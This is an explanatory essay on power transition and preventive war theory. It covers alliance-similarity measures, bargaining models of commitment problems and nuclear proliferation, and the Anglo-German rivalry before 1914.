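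Balance-of-power theory concerns all the great powers together, so some researchers have looked at how concentrated power is among them. Singer, Bremer and Stuckey did this in 1972 for the years from 1820 to 1965. If *n* is the number of major powers and each *s* is one state's share of their combined capabilities, their index is

concentration = √[(Σ*s*² − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)]

The index measures how concentrated power is, from 0 when all the powers are equal to 1 when a single state holds everything. Less concentrated power went with less war among the major powers in the nineteenth century, as balance theorists would expect, but with more war in the twentieth.

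Edward Mansfield later found that wars involving major powers were most common at intermediate concentrations of power, which could fit both patterns. Each side would then be right about one end of the scale. But his finding is based on few wars, and much besides the concentration of power changed between the Congress of Vienna and the Cold War.

Concentration is also a poor measure of how close the second state is to the first, which is what Organski cared about. If four powers have shares of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, the leader is well ahead and the concentration index is about 0.26. If the shares are 40%, 40%, 10% and 10%, the top two are equal, but the index rises to 0.35. Evidence that concentrated systems are peaceful therefore does not show that a single dominant power keeps the peace.

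Houweling and Siccama combined the two levels. They suggested that an overtaking makes two states more likely to fight, and that the fighting spreads when power is widely dispersed, because no state is strong enough to stop it. They noted that Britain's share of the great powers' capabilities was lower in 1914 and 1939 than at any time since 1816. This is a plausible account of how both theories could describe part of the same process, but it is still only a suggestion because it rests on two world wars.

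Kim and Morrow reach a similar view by a different argument. They think no government starts a war it expects to be long and bloody, so a transition can cause a big war only indirectly, by causing a small one that grows if other powers have enough at stake to join. The Thirty Years' War began with a revolt in Bohemia, the First World War with Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia, and the Second with Germany's attack on Poland. Each of these opening conflicts was between very unequal sides.

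All the studies that count pairs of states share a limit: they don't capture how one pair's war leads to another's. According to Danilovic, in *When the Stakes are High*, the most common and most dangerous disputes between major powers are about third countries. A dataset of pairs records that Germany and Britain went to war in 1914, and that Austria-Hungary and Serbia did too, but not that the war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia led to the one between Germany and Britain. It can show that Germany and Britain were near parity when they fought, but not that parity had much to do with why they fought.

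In *The Past and Future of War*, Lebow looked at motives instead. He compiled a dataset of wars since 1648 and concluded that rising, great and dominant powers fought mostly for standing, meaning their rank in the eyes of others, and seldom for security or material gain. He found no support for either power transition or balance-of-power theory. Motives are harder to code than steel production, and a challenger that wants a higher rank resembles Organski's dissatisfied state. Still, a correlation between overtaking and war would not show what the two sides were fighting about.

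There have been too few great-power wars for better statistics to remove much of this uncertainty. Houweling and Siccama cite a count of 64 wars between 1495 and 1975 with great powers on both sides, very few of which became world wars. Of the 64, only the Korean War began after the invention of nuclear weapons, and China had none at the time. The record therefore contains no war between two nuclear-armed great powers, so any estimate of how parity affects the risk of one has to assume that governments with nuclear weapons respond to power shifts much as governments without them did.

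## Measuring whether a rising power is dissatisfied

Most statistical tests of parity measure only power, but power transition theory also requires the rising state to be dissatisfied. If researchers infer dissatisfaction from war, no case can contradict the theory, because they will classify every challenger as dissatisfied if it attacked and satisfied if it did not. Organski and Kugler conceded that they had no independent measure of dissatisfaction in their 1980 test. Dissatisfaction is supposed to explain why only half of the overtakings they counted led to war, so their test left out a central part of the theory.

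Organski's early description of rising states makes the problem worse. Greve and Levy (2017), in *Power Transitions, Status Dissatisfaction, and War*, quote his view that such states are "unwilling to accept a subordinate position" when dominance would bring them much greater benefits. If that is true of every strong rising state, dissatisfaction comes with power and is not a separate condition. Organski and Kugler also claimed that satisfied powers do not fight. Greve and Levy reply that Britain did in 1914 and 1939, and the United States did in 1917 and 1941. A defender can narrow the claim to satisfied powers not starting great wars. This is more plausible, but it still requires identifying the satisfied powers in advance.

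### Reading satisfaction from alliances

The most common method infers a state's satisfaction from its alliances. Researchers grade its commitment to every state in the system: 0 for no alliance, 1 for an entente (a promise to consult), 2 for a promise of neutrality or non-aggression, and 3 for a defence pact. If a rising state's grades resemble the dominant power's, they infer that the two have similar interests and that the rising state is satisfied with the order.

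Bruce Bueno de Mesquita proposed in 1975 to compare the lists with Kendall's tau-b, a measure of whether two rankings agree. It takes every possible pair of partners and checks whether both states rank the two partners in the same order:

tau-b = (*C* − *D*) / √[(*N* − *T*₁)(*N* − *T*₂)]

*C* is the number of pairs that the states rank in the same order, *D* the number they rank in opposite orders, and *N* the total number of pairs. *T*₁ is the number of pairs that the first state grades equally, and *T*₂ is the number that the second state grades equally. The score runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no association.

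Curtis Signorino and Jeffrey Ritter objected in 1999 that tau-b compares rankings instead of commitments. Two states that rank all their partners alike score a perfect 1, even if one has promised to defend those partners and the other only to consult them. They proposed a measure called S, which adds up the differences between the two states' grades:

S = 1 − 2 × (summed distance ÷ maximum possible distance)

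S also runs from −1 to 1, but it can rate two states as closely aligned when they have no alliance ties in common. Suppose that in a system of 40 states, A and B have only one defence pact each, with different partners. Their grades differ by 3 for each of the two partners, so the summed distance is 6, out of a maximum of 40 × 3 = 120. S is therefore 1 − 2 × 6/120 = 0.9.

S = 1 − 2 × (6 ÷ 120) = 0.9

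A and B share no ally, yet their S score is almost as high as that of two states with identical alliances, because S counts the 38 states that neither is allied with as 38 agreements. Their tau-b is about −0.03, which correctly indicates no association. In practice, researchers also enter each state as its own ally, which would lower S to 0.8 and tau-b to about −0.05.

### Correcting for chance

Häge (2011), in *Choice or Circumstance?*, proposed comparing the observed disagreement between two states with the disagreement one would expect if each had picked its partners at random:

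corrected similarity = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

A and B disagree about 2 of the 40 states, or 5%. Each is allied with one state in 40, so by chance they would disagree about 2 × (1/40) × (39/40), or 4.875%. The corrected score is 1 − (5 ÷ 4.875), or about −0.03. Häge showed that S uses the same formula but fixes the expected disagreement at 50%, as if every state were allied with half the world. S for A and B is therefore 1 − (5 ÷ 50), or 0.9.

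Häge recommends two scores that correct for chance agreement. Cohen's kappa estimates chance agreement from each state's own number of alliances, while Scott's pi uses the average of the two states' numbers. Kappa suits alliances, because the United States can maintain many more of them than Luxembourg can. Pi suits votes at the United Nations, because voting takes about the same effort for every country.

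The choice of score can change the results. Measured by S, Britain's interests were closer to China's than to America's throughout the Cold War. The corrected scores put Britain close to the United States and France, and its scores with China and the Soviet Union are negative for most of the period. Häge also used UN votes to repeat part of Erik Gartzke's 2007 study on the causes of war. With S, states with similar positions appeared significantly more likely to fight each other, but similarity had no significant effect with kappa or pi.

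Signorino and Ritter's own remedy was to weight states by their CINC scores, so that powerful states count more. Miller (2026), in *Some Comments on (Weighting) Alliance Measures of Foreign Policy Similarity*, recalculates their example of Germany and Russia in 1914. Unweighted S is 0.4, tau-b is 0.03 and weighted S is −0.46, so the same alliances can indicate moderate similarity, none, or moderate hostility. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.06 if one counts only whether an alliance exists, so it removes the misleading similarity but does not detect the hostility.

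The weighted score looks best in this case, but Häge and Miller advise against relying on it because a few large states dominate the result. Miller points out that in 1950 the score for Israel and Jordan would depend more on their relations with India than on those with Egypt.

### What the alliance studies found

Woosang Kim used tau-b to compare challengers with the dominant power. In a 2002 study of East Asia from 1860 to 1993, he found that, as power transition theory predicts, war was more likely when the challenger was dissatisfied and the two sides, including their allies, were near parity.

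Lemke and Reed (1996), in *Regime types and status quo evaluations*, used satisfaction with the existing order to explain why democracies rarely or never fight each other. They found a tentative link between a state's type of government and its view of that order. Britain and the United States led the order, so other democracies may have kept the peace because it suited them all. This explanation is difficult to test with alliances because many democracies were allied with the United States against the Soviet Union after 1945, and a common enemy could explain both their similar alliances and the peace between them.

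*The Paradox of Power Asymmetry* (2017) reports that weaker states whose alliances differ from the hegemon's start more militarised disputes, and that dissatisfied ones are more likely to challenge the hegemon when it is busy with another war. This suggests that a state's alliances give some indication of its discontent. But these states were far from parity with the hegemon, so dissatisfaction seems able to cause at least minor conflicts without parity.

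All these studies assume that alliances show what a state thinks of the international order, and there are good reasons to doubt this. Miller notes that only about 35% of the alliances in a leading dataset include a promise of defence, while 56% include a promise not to attack each other. Governments often make promises of the second kind because they distrust each other. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia formed the League of the Three Emperors in 1873, seven years after Prussia and Austria had been at war. Miller also doubts that a non-aggression pledge should outrank a promise to consult. Russia signed a non-aggression pledge with Belize in 2018, which seems to reveal little about either country's view of the international order.

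Alliances also depend on geography and threat. Luxembourg and Bolivia could not defend each other, so their lack of a pact is not evidence of their preferences. The United States had no alliances when it overtook Britain, so this method cannot confirm that it was satisfied, although this is the theory's main example of a peaceful overtaking. A state that is satisfied with the order will still look for allies if it fears an attack, so an alliance score may partly measure the expectation of war. That would bring back the circularity the score was meant to remove.

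The method also makes the dominant power satisfied by definition, because it compares every state's alliances with the dominant power's own. In *The United States and the Status Quo*, Barber asks whether a hegemon's satisfaction is innate. Researchers cannot answer that question if they use the dominant power as the standard of satisfaction.

### Arms, votes and interest rates

Suzanne Werner and Jacek Kugler looked at military build-ups instead. They reasoned that a challenger arming faster than the dominant power probably intends to change the order, and found that such build-ups were dangerous mainly when the two states were near parity. Greve and Levy object that a satisfied state will also arm if its rival does. A build-up is also part of preparing for war, so it may predict war whatever the government thinks of the order.

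Votes in the UN General Assembly cover nearly every country and a wide range of issues, but they begin only in 1946, after the great wars the theory mainly addresses. Voting records also omit resolutions that the assembly adopts without a vote, a problem that Häge and Hug (2016) examine in *Consensus decisions and similarity measures in international organisations*. Suppose the assembly adopts 70 of 100 resolutions by consensus, and two states vote alike on 15 of the other 30. They agree on 50% of the recorded votes but 85% of all decisions. If the share of decisions taken by consensus changes from year to year, the states can seem to move together or apart without changing their views.

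Trade is another possible measure. Greve and Levy think informal ties based on trade or shared interests are probably a better guide than formal alliances. A state that earns a lot from the existing order has a reason to preserve it. But dependence on trade can also be a grievance, as it was for Japan before Pearl Harbor.

Gibler and Kang, in *An Assessment of the Validity of Empirical Measures of State Satisfaction*, proposed measuring satisfaction by the interest rate a government pays on its debt, on the reasoning that a state that can borrow cheaply to develop its economy is doing well under the existing rules. In their comparison, this measure best predicted how satisfied and dissatisfied states behave. But lenders also charge more when they expect a war, and some governments avoid foreign loans. Greve and Levy quote the Japanese finance minister Matsukata, who described borrowing abroad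 as "submitting to foreign control".

Gibler and Kang's more troubling finding was that the existing indicators of dissatisfaction hardly correlate with each other. Two researchers who each report that dissatisfaction leads to war may therefore be describing different sets of states, so their results do not necessarily support each other.

Part of the trouble is that the theory never explained why growth makes some states dissatisfied and others content. Sample (2018), in *Power, Wealth, and Satisfaction*, argues that increasing wealth makes a state more satisfied with the global order, and that this effect has to be separated from the effects of increasing power. She also argues that dissatisfaction between two particular states is most severe when they have a conflict over territory. Evidence on pairs of states from 1950 to 2001 strongly supported both ideas.

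Using wealth and territorial claims to measure dissatisfaction is an improvement because researchers can observe both before a war. But no state overtook the leading economy in the years studied, so the study cannot show how a rich challenger behaves at the top of the system. Territorial disputes may also lead to war because land is valuable and hard to share, whatever the two states think of the wider order.

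### Japan's grievance in 1894

None of these indicators measures the gap between what a state receives and what it thinks it deserves. Greve and Levy regard this gap as the core of dissatisfaction and argue that it can be in status as well as material benefits. They define status dissatisfaction as the difference between the rank a state believes it has earned and the rank that others grant it. They looked for it in the private and public statements of Japanese leaders before Japan's war with China in 1894–95.

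They found plenty of evidence that Japan was dissatisfied. Western powers had imposed treaties that exempted their citizens from Japanese law, and the statesman Iwakura Tomomi said that the treaties "disgraced the Japanese empire". Japanese leaders also resented China's position at the top of the East Asian hierarchy. They believed that controlling Korea, then a Chinese tributary, would show that Japan was a great power like the European colonial states. The foreign minister, Mutsu Munemitsu, knew that the public would be furious if he withdrew Japanese troops from Korea.

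Japan's dissatisfaction with its status was already strong in the 1870s, so it cannot explain why the war with China began in 1894. Greve and Levy attribute the timing to Japan's growing strength. The military leader Yamagata Aritomo opposed war in 1873 because Japan was not ready, and again in 1884 because it would have been "premature". By 1894 Japan had a modern army and navy, and he supported war. This fits the claim that a state needs both a grievance and the power to act on it before it goes to war.

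The case supports the theory less well if one measures power by GDP, as Organski did, because China's economy was still several times the size of Japan's in 1894. Greve and Levy find parity by comparing the quality and organisation of the two armed forces, which is a sensible way to judge who would win but a different test from Organski's. They also chose a rising state that went to war. A similar study of one that stayed at peace would be harder because, as they admit, leaders are more likely to voice dissatisfaction than satisfaction.

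### Revisionist states

Scholars outside the power transition tradition have debated the same problem under the name of revisionism. A revisionist state wants to change the international order, and a status quo state wants to keep it. In 2003 Alastair Iain Johnston proposed classifying a state by whether it joins international institutions, obeys their rules and tries to change them, and whether it wants a different distribution of power and acts to get one. He later argued that there is no single order to accept or reject. A government may support the rules on trade and oppose those on human rights, so an overall score would hide the difference.

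In 2019, Steve Chan, Weixing Hu and Kai He challenged the common assumption that rising states are revisionist and dominant ones are not. They applied the same behavioural tests to China and the United States and concluded that the dominant power can be the more revisionist of the two. If so, power transition theorists need to measure the dominant power's satisfaction as well as the challenger's. But a dominant power can break rules it helped to write and still want to keep its position, so breaking them does not by itself show that it would start a great war.

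Alexander Cooley, Daniel Nexon and Steven Ward separated the two things that a state might want to change:

| | Accepts the distribution of power | Wants to change the distribution of power |
|---|---|---|
| **Accepts the rules** | Status quo | Positionalist |
| **Wants to change the rules** | Reformist | Revolutionary |

A positionalist state wants a higher rank under the existing rules. If it belongs to all the usual institutions and votes with the majority, it would score as satisfied on most indicators even if it was preparing to displace the leader. The label can also depend heavily on the order in question. Japan in 1894 looks positionalist in its relations with the Western powers, since it was adopting Western law and diplomacy to gain equal rank with them, but revolutionary in East Asia, where it was trying to end Korea's tributary relationship with China.

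Power transition theorists can reasonably reply that random errors in measuring dissatisfaction would usually make its effect look smaller than it is, so the effects that Kim and others found may be underestimates. The indicators may also disagree because each captures a different part of a broad idea. And the theory concerns so few great powers that even a rough measure would help if it could distinguish a state like Germany from one like the United States.

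The first reply works only if the measurement errors are unrelated to war. Errors in measures based on alliances, arms and interest rates probably are related to it, because all three respond to the expectation of war. The second reply is reasonable, but it means researchers should say which kind of dissatisfaction they expect to matter before they test it. The third is the most promising, since historians can study a few governments closely. They would have to judge each government by what its leaders said and did long before the outcome, which is difficult when they already know what happened.

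Kim and Morrow argue that the leader could have foreseen a challenger's rise and made concessions along the way. Even a perfect measure of dissatisfaction would not explain how the challenger's grievances had still built up.

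## Does a faster shift in power make war more likely?

Kim and Morrow expect a leader to grant a challenger's demands as the challenger's power grows, but granting them takes time. Organski worried that there might not be enough time, because industry can increase a country's power much faster than borders and trade rules usually change. A fast shift also frightens the declining state. If it will lose its lead within a few years, it has only those years to attack with a good chance of winning. This is why Copeland's theory treats steep decline as so dangerous.

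A faster shift could also make war less likely. If parity is dangerous, the risk should depend on how long two states remain near it. A challenger whose power grows by 6% a year, against the leader's 2%, takes nearly 12 years to go from 80% of the leader's power to 125%. If its power grows by 10% a year, it takes about six.

These arguments make different assumptions about what the two governments could agree on while power was shifting. Bargaining models state those assumptions openly.

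### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have shared. If both sides can roughly foresee how a war would end, they could agree on similar terms without fighting. Fearon gave three reasons why they might not. They may bluff about their strength, be unable to divide what they want, or be unable to trust each other to keep the agreement.

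Robert Powell developed the last of these ideas in *In the Shadow of Power* (1999) and later work. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), he argues that the problem of indivisible stakes is really one of trust too. Two states that both want the same holy city could draw lots for it, with odds that match their chances in a war. Both would do better than if they fought, but nothing would force the loser to accept the result.

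Suppose two states share benefits worth 1 in every period, and each values the next period's benefits at 0.9 of this period's. The whole stream is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. War does damage worth 1 to each side, and the winner gets all the benefits from then on. A state with a 60% chance of winning can expect 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 from war, and its opponent can expect 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3. These add up to 8, so some peaceful division of the 10 leaves both better off than war would.

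The remaining 2 is the cost of the war, which is the same whether the odds are 50–50 or 90–10. As long as power stays constant and both sides know the odds, neither parity nor preponderance gives them a reason to fight. This seriously challenges both Organski and the balance theorists who think equality keeps the peace.

Bargaining can fail when power is about to shift. Let *D* be what the declining state can expect from war now, *R* what the rising state could expect from war in the next period, δ the discount on the next period's value, and *B* the value of everything there is to divide. War is unavoidable if

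*D* + δ × *R* > *B*

Suppose the declining state's chance of winning will fall from 0.6 to 0.3 in one period. War now is worth 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 to the declining state, and war in the next period will be worth 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 6 to the rising state.

5 + 0.9 × 6 = 10.4

The rising state can give up all of this period's benefits, which are worth 1. It can also promise a generous share later, but nobody will believe a promise that leaves it with less than the 6 it could then get by fighting. Since there is only 10 to divide, the declining state can count on at most 4 from the next period onward, which is worth 3.6 today. Bargaining fails because peace offers the declining state at most 4.6, which is less than it can get by attacking now.

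If the same fall takes three periods, the result changes:

5 + 0.9³ × 6 = 5 + 0.729 × 6 = 9.4

The rising state can now give up everything for three periods, which raises the most the declining state can get from peace to 5.6, so the condition no longer makes war inevitable.

The concessions in this example go in the opposite direction from the ones Kim and Morrow describe. While still weak, the rising state makes concessions to the leader, and it takes more once it is strong. In practice, a rising state would mostly do this by putting off claims it was already strong enough to press. A government with an impatient public may find that difficult, even if waiting is clearly in its interest.

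The cost of war matters as much as speed. If war cost each side 5 instead of 1, a state that was certain to win today and certain to lose tomorrow would not have to attack, because 5 + 0.9 × 5 is only 9.5. Between nuclear powers that could destroy most of what they were fighting over, even a very fast shift should allow a bargain. These powers could still fight by mistake, since the condition assumes that both sides know the odds and the costs.

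### Shifts without economic growth

Powell showed that the same condition applies to shifts in power not caused by growth. If striking first brings a large advantage, a state that keeps negotiating shifts power to its opponent by giving it the chance to strike first. States may also bargain over something that is itself a source of military strength, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. A state that gives up such a source is weaker in the next round of bargaining.

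Fearon found that a concession that strengthens the other side need not lead to war, even though it invites further demands. If each small piece of territory changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the weaker side can keep giving way, and each new demand is one it is just willing to accept. In Powell's version, bargaining is certain to break down only when one concession causes a large jump in the odds, for example when it includes the only defensible mountain pass. This supports the idea that sudden shifts are more dangerous than gradual ones, even when the total shift is the same.

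Power can also shift within a country. Powell describes a ruling faction that expects to lose office if it accepts a settlement and to keep office if it wins a war. Its domestic rivals would benefit from peace and could compensate it, but the faction cannot trust them to do so once they are in power. The faction may choose war even though the country as a whole would be better off with the settlement.

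Powell also describes a cause of war that requires no shift in power, which is the yearly expense of deterrence. In the example, war leaves the two sides with 8 of the original 10. If permanent armament used up more than 2, and a decisive war would make it unnecessary, fighting could leave them with more to share than an armed peace. Powell interprets President Eisenhower's 1953 remarks about starting a war this way, because Eisenhower thought the United States could deter the Soviet Union but feared the endless expense. A declining state that considers attacking may therefore be reacting more to the cost of the rivalry than to its decline.

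### Slow shifts and patient governments

Slow shifts look safe in the example partly because its governments are impatient. A state that discounts the future by 10% a year values a benefit six and a half years away about half as much as the same benefit today. Krainin (2015) showed that relatively slow but persistent shifts can also cause preventive war, and that the war may come only after a delay.

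With a discount of 0.99, the stream of benefits is worth 100. If war again costs each side a tenth of the total, which is now 10, and the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.6 to 0.3 over three periods, then

50 + 0.99³ × 60 = 50 + 0.970 × 60 = 108

This exceeds 100, so war is unavoidable, although no single period's shift would be enough to cause it. The table shows how patience and the speed of the shift affect the result when the chance of winning falls evenly from 0.6 to 0.3.

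| Discount per period | Periods the shift takes | Combined value of war | Total to divide | Is war forced? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 10.4 | 10 | Yes |
| 0.90 | 3 | 9.4 | 10 | No |
| 0.99 | 3 | 108.2 | 100 | Yes |
| 0.99 | 18 | 100.1 | 100 | Yes, barely |
| 0.99 | 25 | 96.7 | 100 | No |

In the fourth row, the declining state would prefer war even if the rising state gave up everything for 18 periods. Those 18 periods and its later share are together worth 49.9 to the declining state, slightly less than the 50 it expects from war.

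War can be delayed when the shift begins late. Suppose the odds will stay the same for ten periods and then move by the same 30 points over the next fifteen. At the start, the end of the shift is 25 periods away, so the two states can share the benefits peacefully. After seven periods, the end is only 18 periods away, so under the condition war must break out even though the odds have not yet changed.

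Krainin's result connects the slow economic changes in Organski's theory with Fearon and Powell's explanation of war. It also means that historians need to know how far ahead governments were looking before they can call a shift fast or slow. But the slowest shifts force war only if governments are extraordinarily patient. A government with a discount factor of 0.99 a year gives half weight to benefits 69 years away. At a more ordinary discount rate of 3% a year, the same shift would force war only if it took five years or less, so speed probably does matter for most governments.

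### Weapons programmes and suspicion

Economic growth rarely changes the odds of victory by 30 points in five years. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, argue that economic shifts that are both large and rapid are very rare. They also point out that in the standard models a rising state has no reason to attack, since it gains by waiting, yet Germany and Japan attacked in the Second World War. They explain such wars by treating a state's growth as dependent on its international economic environment, so the state cannot be sure that waiting will make it stronger.

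A new weapon, or perhaps a breakthrough in AI, could shift power much faster than economic growth. But a government can decide not to build a weapon if it expects that doing so would provoke an attack. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Debs and Monteiro showed that when a state's rival can see whether it is arming, the threat of preventive war deters it from arming and there is no war. When a state can arm secretly, it may be tempted to finish before its rival notices. The rival knows this, so it may attack on suspicion alone.

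Suppose a government values attacking its neighbour at 5, living beside an unarmed neighbour at 7, and living beside a nuclear-armed one at 4. Attacking is then the better choice if it thinks the chance of a secret and successful weapons programme is above two-thirds. If the attack were easier and worth 6, any chance above one-third would be enough. A state that can win easily therefore needs less evidence to attack, so it will more often attack a country that was not building weapons.

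Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq's nuclear programme was much more advanced than Western intelligence had believed. The inspectors left in 1998, and American intelligence agencies judged in October 2002 that Iraq had no nuclear weapon but would probably have one within the decade if nobody stopped it. The United States expected to defeat the Iraqi army quickly, and did. American investigators then found that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

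The case shows that an imagined shift in power, like a real one, can contribute to a war. It fits the theory less well in other respects. Inspectors had returned in November 2002, and the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council in March 2003 that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States could have reduced its uncertainty by waiting a few more months. It had also made the removal of Saddam Hussein official policy in 1998, so fear of an Iraqi bomb was not its only reason to invade.

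Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, model one state that invests in a bomb while another watches with imperfect intelligence. Both the programme's progress and the watcher's discovery of it depend partly on chance. The watcher usually waits to attack until the bomb seems close, because the programme may stall and make an early war unnecessary. It may wait too long and be surprised by a finished weapon, or overestimate the programme's progress and attack by mistake. Bas and Coe find that no war occurs once the programme has succeeded, because power has stopped shifting and the two states can bargain again.

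Bas and Coe also compared the model with the historical record. They found that a programme's progress, and intelligence estimates of it, explained most encounters between states seeking the bomb and states that might have attacked them. This is better evidence on the effects of speed than most comparisons of economic growth, because the governments were trying to estimate when the shift would happen. Bas and Coe concluded that slowing weapons programmes or monitoring them better may encourage more states to start one. A rival with good intelligence, for example, can safely wait longer before attacking, which makes the early years of a programme less risky for the state that starts it.

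Bas and Coe (2018) asked when a state and its rival could agree to end the state's nuclear weapons programme. They expect deals early, when the programme is rudimentary, or late, when it seems close to success, but not in between. A late deal has to be more generous, and the threat of immediate attack enforces it. A state that expects such an offer will refuse an early deal and continue its programme. The most dangerous point in a power shift may therefore also be a good time to negotiate.

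A declining state has choices besides attacking or accepting its rival's terms. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) adds trade barriers to the standard model. The barriers shrink what the two sides have to divide, so the declining state has less to win by fighting, even though its rival gains power just as quickly. In the model, the result may be a wasteful peace instead of a war. This suggests that economic hostility during a power shift is not always a step towards fighting.

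*Putin's Preventive War*, published in 2025, argues that Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is consistent with the logic of preventive war. It lists China's 1950 intervention in Korea as an earlier example, since China wanted to stop the United States from unifying Korea and stationing forces on the Chinese border. Ukraine was not about to overtake Russia, but as Levy observes, even a limited shift in power can weaken the stronger state's bargaining position and lead it to use force.

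Fear of a shift in power is a plausible partial explanation for Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Ukraine's army was improving with Western help, and Russia could reasonably expect a later war to be harder. But President Putin had also publicly denied that Ukrainians were a separate people, which gave him an aim that Ukrainian military restraint would not have satisfied. In 2008, NATO had promised Ukraine eventual membership without setting a date. It is therefore hard to say how fast the Russian government thought power was shifting, or whether a slower shift would have prevented the war.

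### Testing the effect of speed

Kim and Morrow's 1992 study was an early attempt to model and test the effect of speed. In their model, a rising state is more willing to fight when its power grows slowly, because it gains less by waiting. Faster growth may therefore make the challenger less likely to attack but the leader more likely to. Their statistical test on great powers found no clear effect of speed on the likelihood of war. That is evidence against a strong general effect, but the two opposing effects could also have cancelled each other out.

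Kim and Morrow doubted that overtaking the leader had any special effect. If both sides foresee a shift in power, it should affect their bargaining in much the same way whether it brings the rising state to 70%, 100% or 130% of the leader's power. Fearon's and Powell's models support this view, since their condition for war depends on how far the odds of winning will move, not on when the two states become equal.

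Later research has given mixed results. *Power Parity, Alliance, Differential Growth, and Great Power Wars* (2003) found that war was related to differences in how fast states gained allies. It attributed this to states looking for allies before they fight. If so, a rapid change in alliances may be a sign of approaching war rather than its cause.

*When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* (Lee, 2006) compared twelve power shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945. It argued that war was likely when the declining state planned a war of manoeuvre, which aims at a quick victory, and unlikely when it planned a war of attrition. This agrees with the bargaining models, because a government that expects a short war will also expect to lose fewer lives and spend less money. But a government that has already decided to attack has good reason to prepare for a quick victory, so the strategy may partly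 result from the decision. Twelve cases are also too few to separate the effect of strategy from that of the speed of the power shift.

*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) provides the most direct support for the preventive motive. Earlier tests mostly used states' actual power, although the theory is about the power that leaders expected them to have. The 2015 study instead used a statistical forecast of future power. As a state's expected chance of winning a future war increased, other states became more likely to start a war against it. The forecast is only a substitute for what leaders believed. The result also concerns the size of expected gains, not their speed, so it supports the view that faster shifts are more dangerous only to the extent that large gains were also quick.

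Borrowing may also affect whether a shift leads to war. In the one-period example, the rising state could offer at most 4.6 when its rival wanted 5. If it could borrow 0.5 abroad and hand that over immediately, both sides would be better off than in a war. The rising state would owe the money to its lenders, so its rival would not have to trust a promise about the future. *Preventive war and sovereign debt* (2022) added a bond market to the standard model and found that higher interest rates on government debt make war more likely. It also found that the most dangerous shifts are unlikely but extreme. A state that might not become powerful is a risky borrower, and its rival has much to fear if it does.

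The study added interest rates to Lemke's test of the preventive motive, using pairs of major powers from 1816 to 1992, and found evidence for their effect. Lemke had found no consistent effect of the motive itself, possibly because his cases mixed states that could afford to compensate a declining rival with states that could not. But lenders also raise their rates when they expect a war, so the direction of cause and effect is uncertain.

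Speed is hard to measure in all of these tests. Annual figures for steel or population barely change when a state gains a new weapon, and they don't change when a government only imagines that its rival is arming, as in 2003. A successful preventive attack also keeps the shift out of the data. For example, the increase in Iraqi power that Israel feared in 1981 never appeared in any index, because Israel bombed the reactor. The data also omit the power that states would have gained if they hadn't given up weapons programmes for fear of an attack. Researchers who count only completed shifts therefore leave out many of the cases in which speed may have mattered most.

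## Britain, Germany and the war of 1914

Theorists of power shifts all try to explain the First World War. Lee, who studied how military strategy affects such shifts, calls the war the theories' "main battleground". Two shifts in power alarmed European governments before 1914. Germany was catching up with Britain, the leading naval and commercial power, and Russia was rebuilding its army and railways on Germany's eastern border. The first shift matters most in Organski's power transition theory, and the second in Copeland's theory of preventive war by declining powers.

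### When Germany caught up

The table's output estimates come from the economic historian Angus Maddison, and its figures for steel and warship tonnage come largely from Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987). Output is in billions of 1990 dollars, adjusted for differences in prices.

| | Britain | Germany | Russia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Output, 1870** | 100 | 72 | 84 | 98 |
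| **Output, 1913** | 225 | 237 | 232 | 517 |
| **Steel, 1880 (million tons)** | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| **Steel, 1913 (million tons)** | 7.7 | 17.6 | 4.8 | 31.8 |
| **Warships, 1880 (thousand tons)** | 650 | 88 | 200 | 169 |
| **Warships, 1914 (thousand tons)** | 2,714 | 1,305 | 679 | 985 |

Germany passed Britain in steel production in 1893 and in total output in about 1910. Its CINC score passed Britain's in the first decade of the century. Correlates of War figures for 1914, copied on the fan wiki site Fandom, give scores of about 0.158 for Germany, 0.138 for Britain, 0.111 for Russia and 0.207 for the United States, though that year's military spending includes the first months of the war. Germany never overtook Britain at sea, although its naval tonnage rose from 27% of Britain's in 1900 to 48% in 1914. When war broke out, Britain had 29 modern battleships and battlecruisers to Germany's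 17.

Germany overtook Britain two decades before the war, about four years before it, or not at all, depending on the measure. The date based on output, about four years before the war, fits *The War Ledger*, which expected the challenger to attack soon after passing the leader. But Maddison's figure for British output excludes the empire. Including India alone would nearly double it, although India's poor agricultural economy added much less to British military strength than that suggests.

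### Germany as Britain's challenger

In power transition theory, Germany counts as a dissatisfied latecomer. In 1897 its foreign secretary, Bernhard von Bülow, demanded a "place in the sun", and the navy laws of 1898 and 1900 began a large battleship programme. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who designed the programme, reasoned that even a fleet smaller than Britain's would win concessions, because Britain would avoid a war that left the Royal Navy too damaged to face France and Russia.

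Britain built more ships instead. It launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a faster and more heavily armed type of battleship, in 1906, and brought much of its fleet home to face Germany. It also settled its colonial quarrels with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907, so Tirpitz could no longer rely on them as enemies of Britain, as his plan required. The National Interest's *China and America* describes a contest in which Britain wanted to keep its leading place and Germany wanted recognition of its growing power. It cites the historian Zara Steiner's observation that the two countries had no tangible conflicts of interest. Power transition theory can explain this better than most theories, because it holds that the two states disagree about the order itself.

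The naval race is weaker evidence than it looks. Britain had already had a naval race with France and Russia, which ended in agreements. According to Military Strategy Magazine, Britain's naval bill of 1889 committed it to a fleet at least equal to any two others, both rivals raised their spending in response, and Britain then added to its own programme. The race with Germany was also fading by 1912, when Germany began to give priority to its army because it could not afford both a fleet to rival Britain's and an army to face France and Russia. In early 1913 Tirpitz accepted a ratio of 16 British battleships to 10 German ones.

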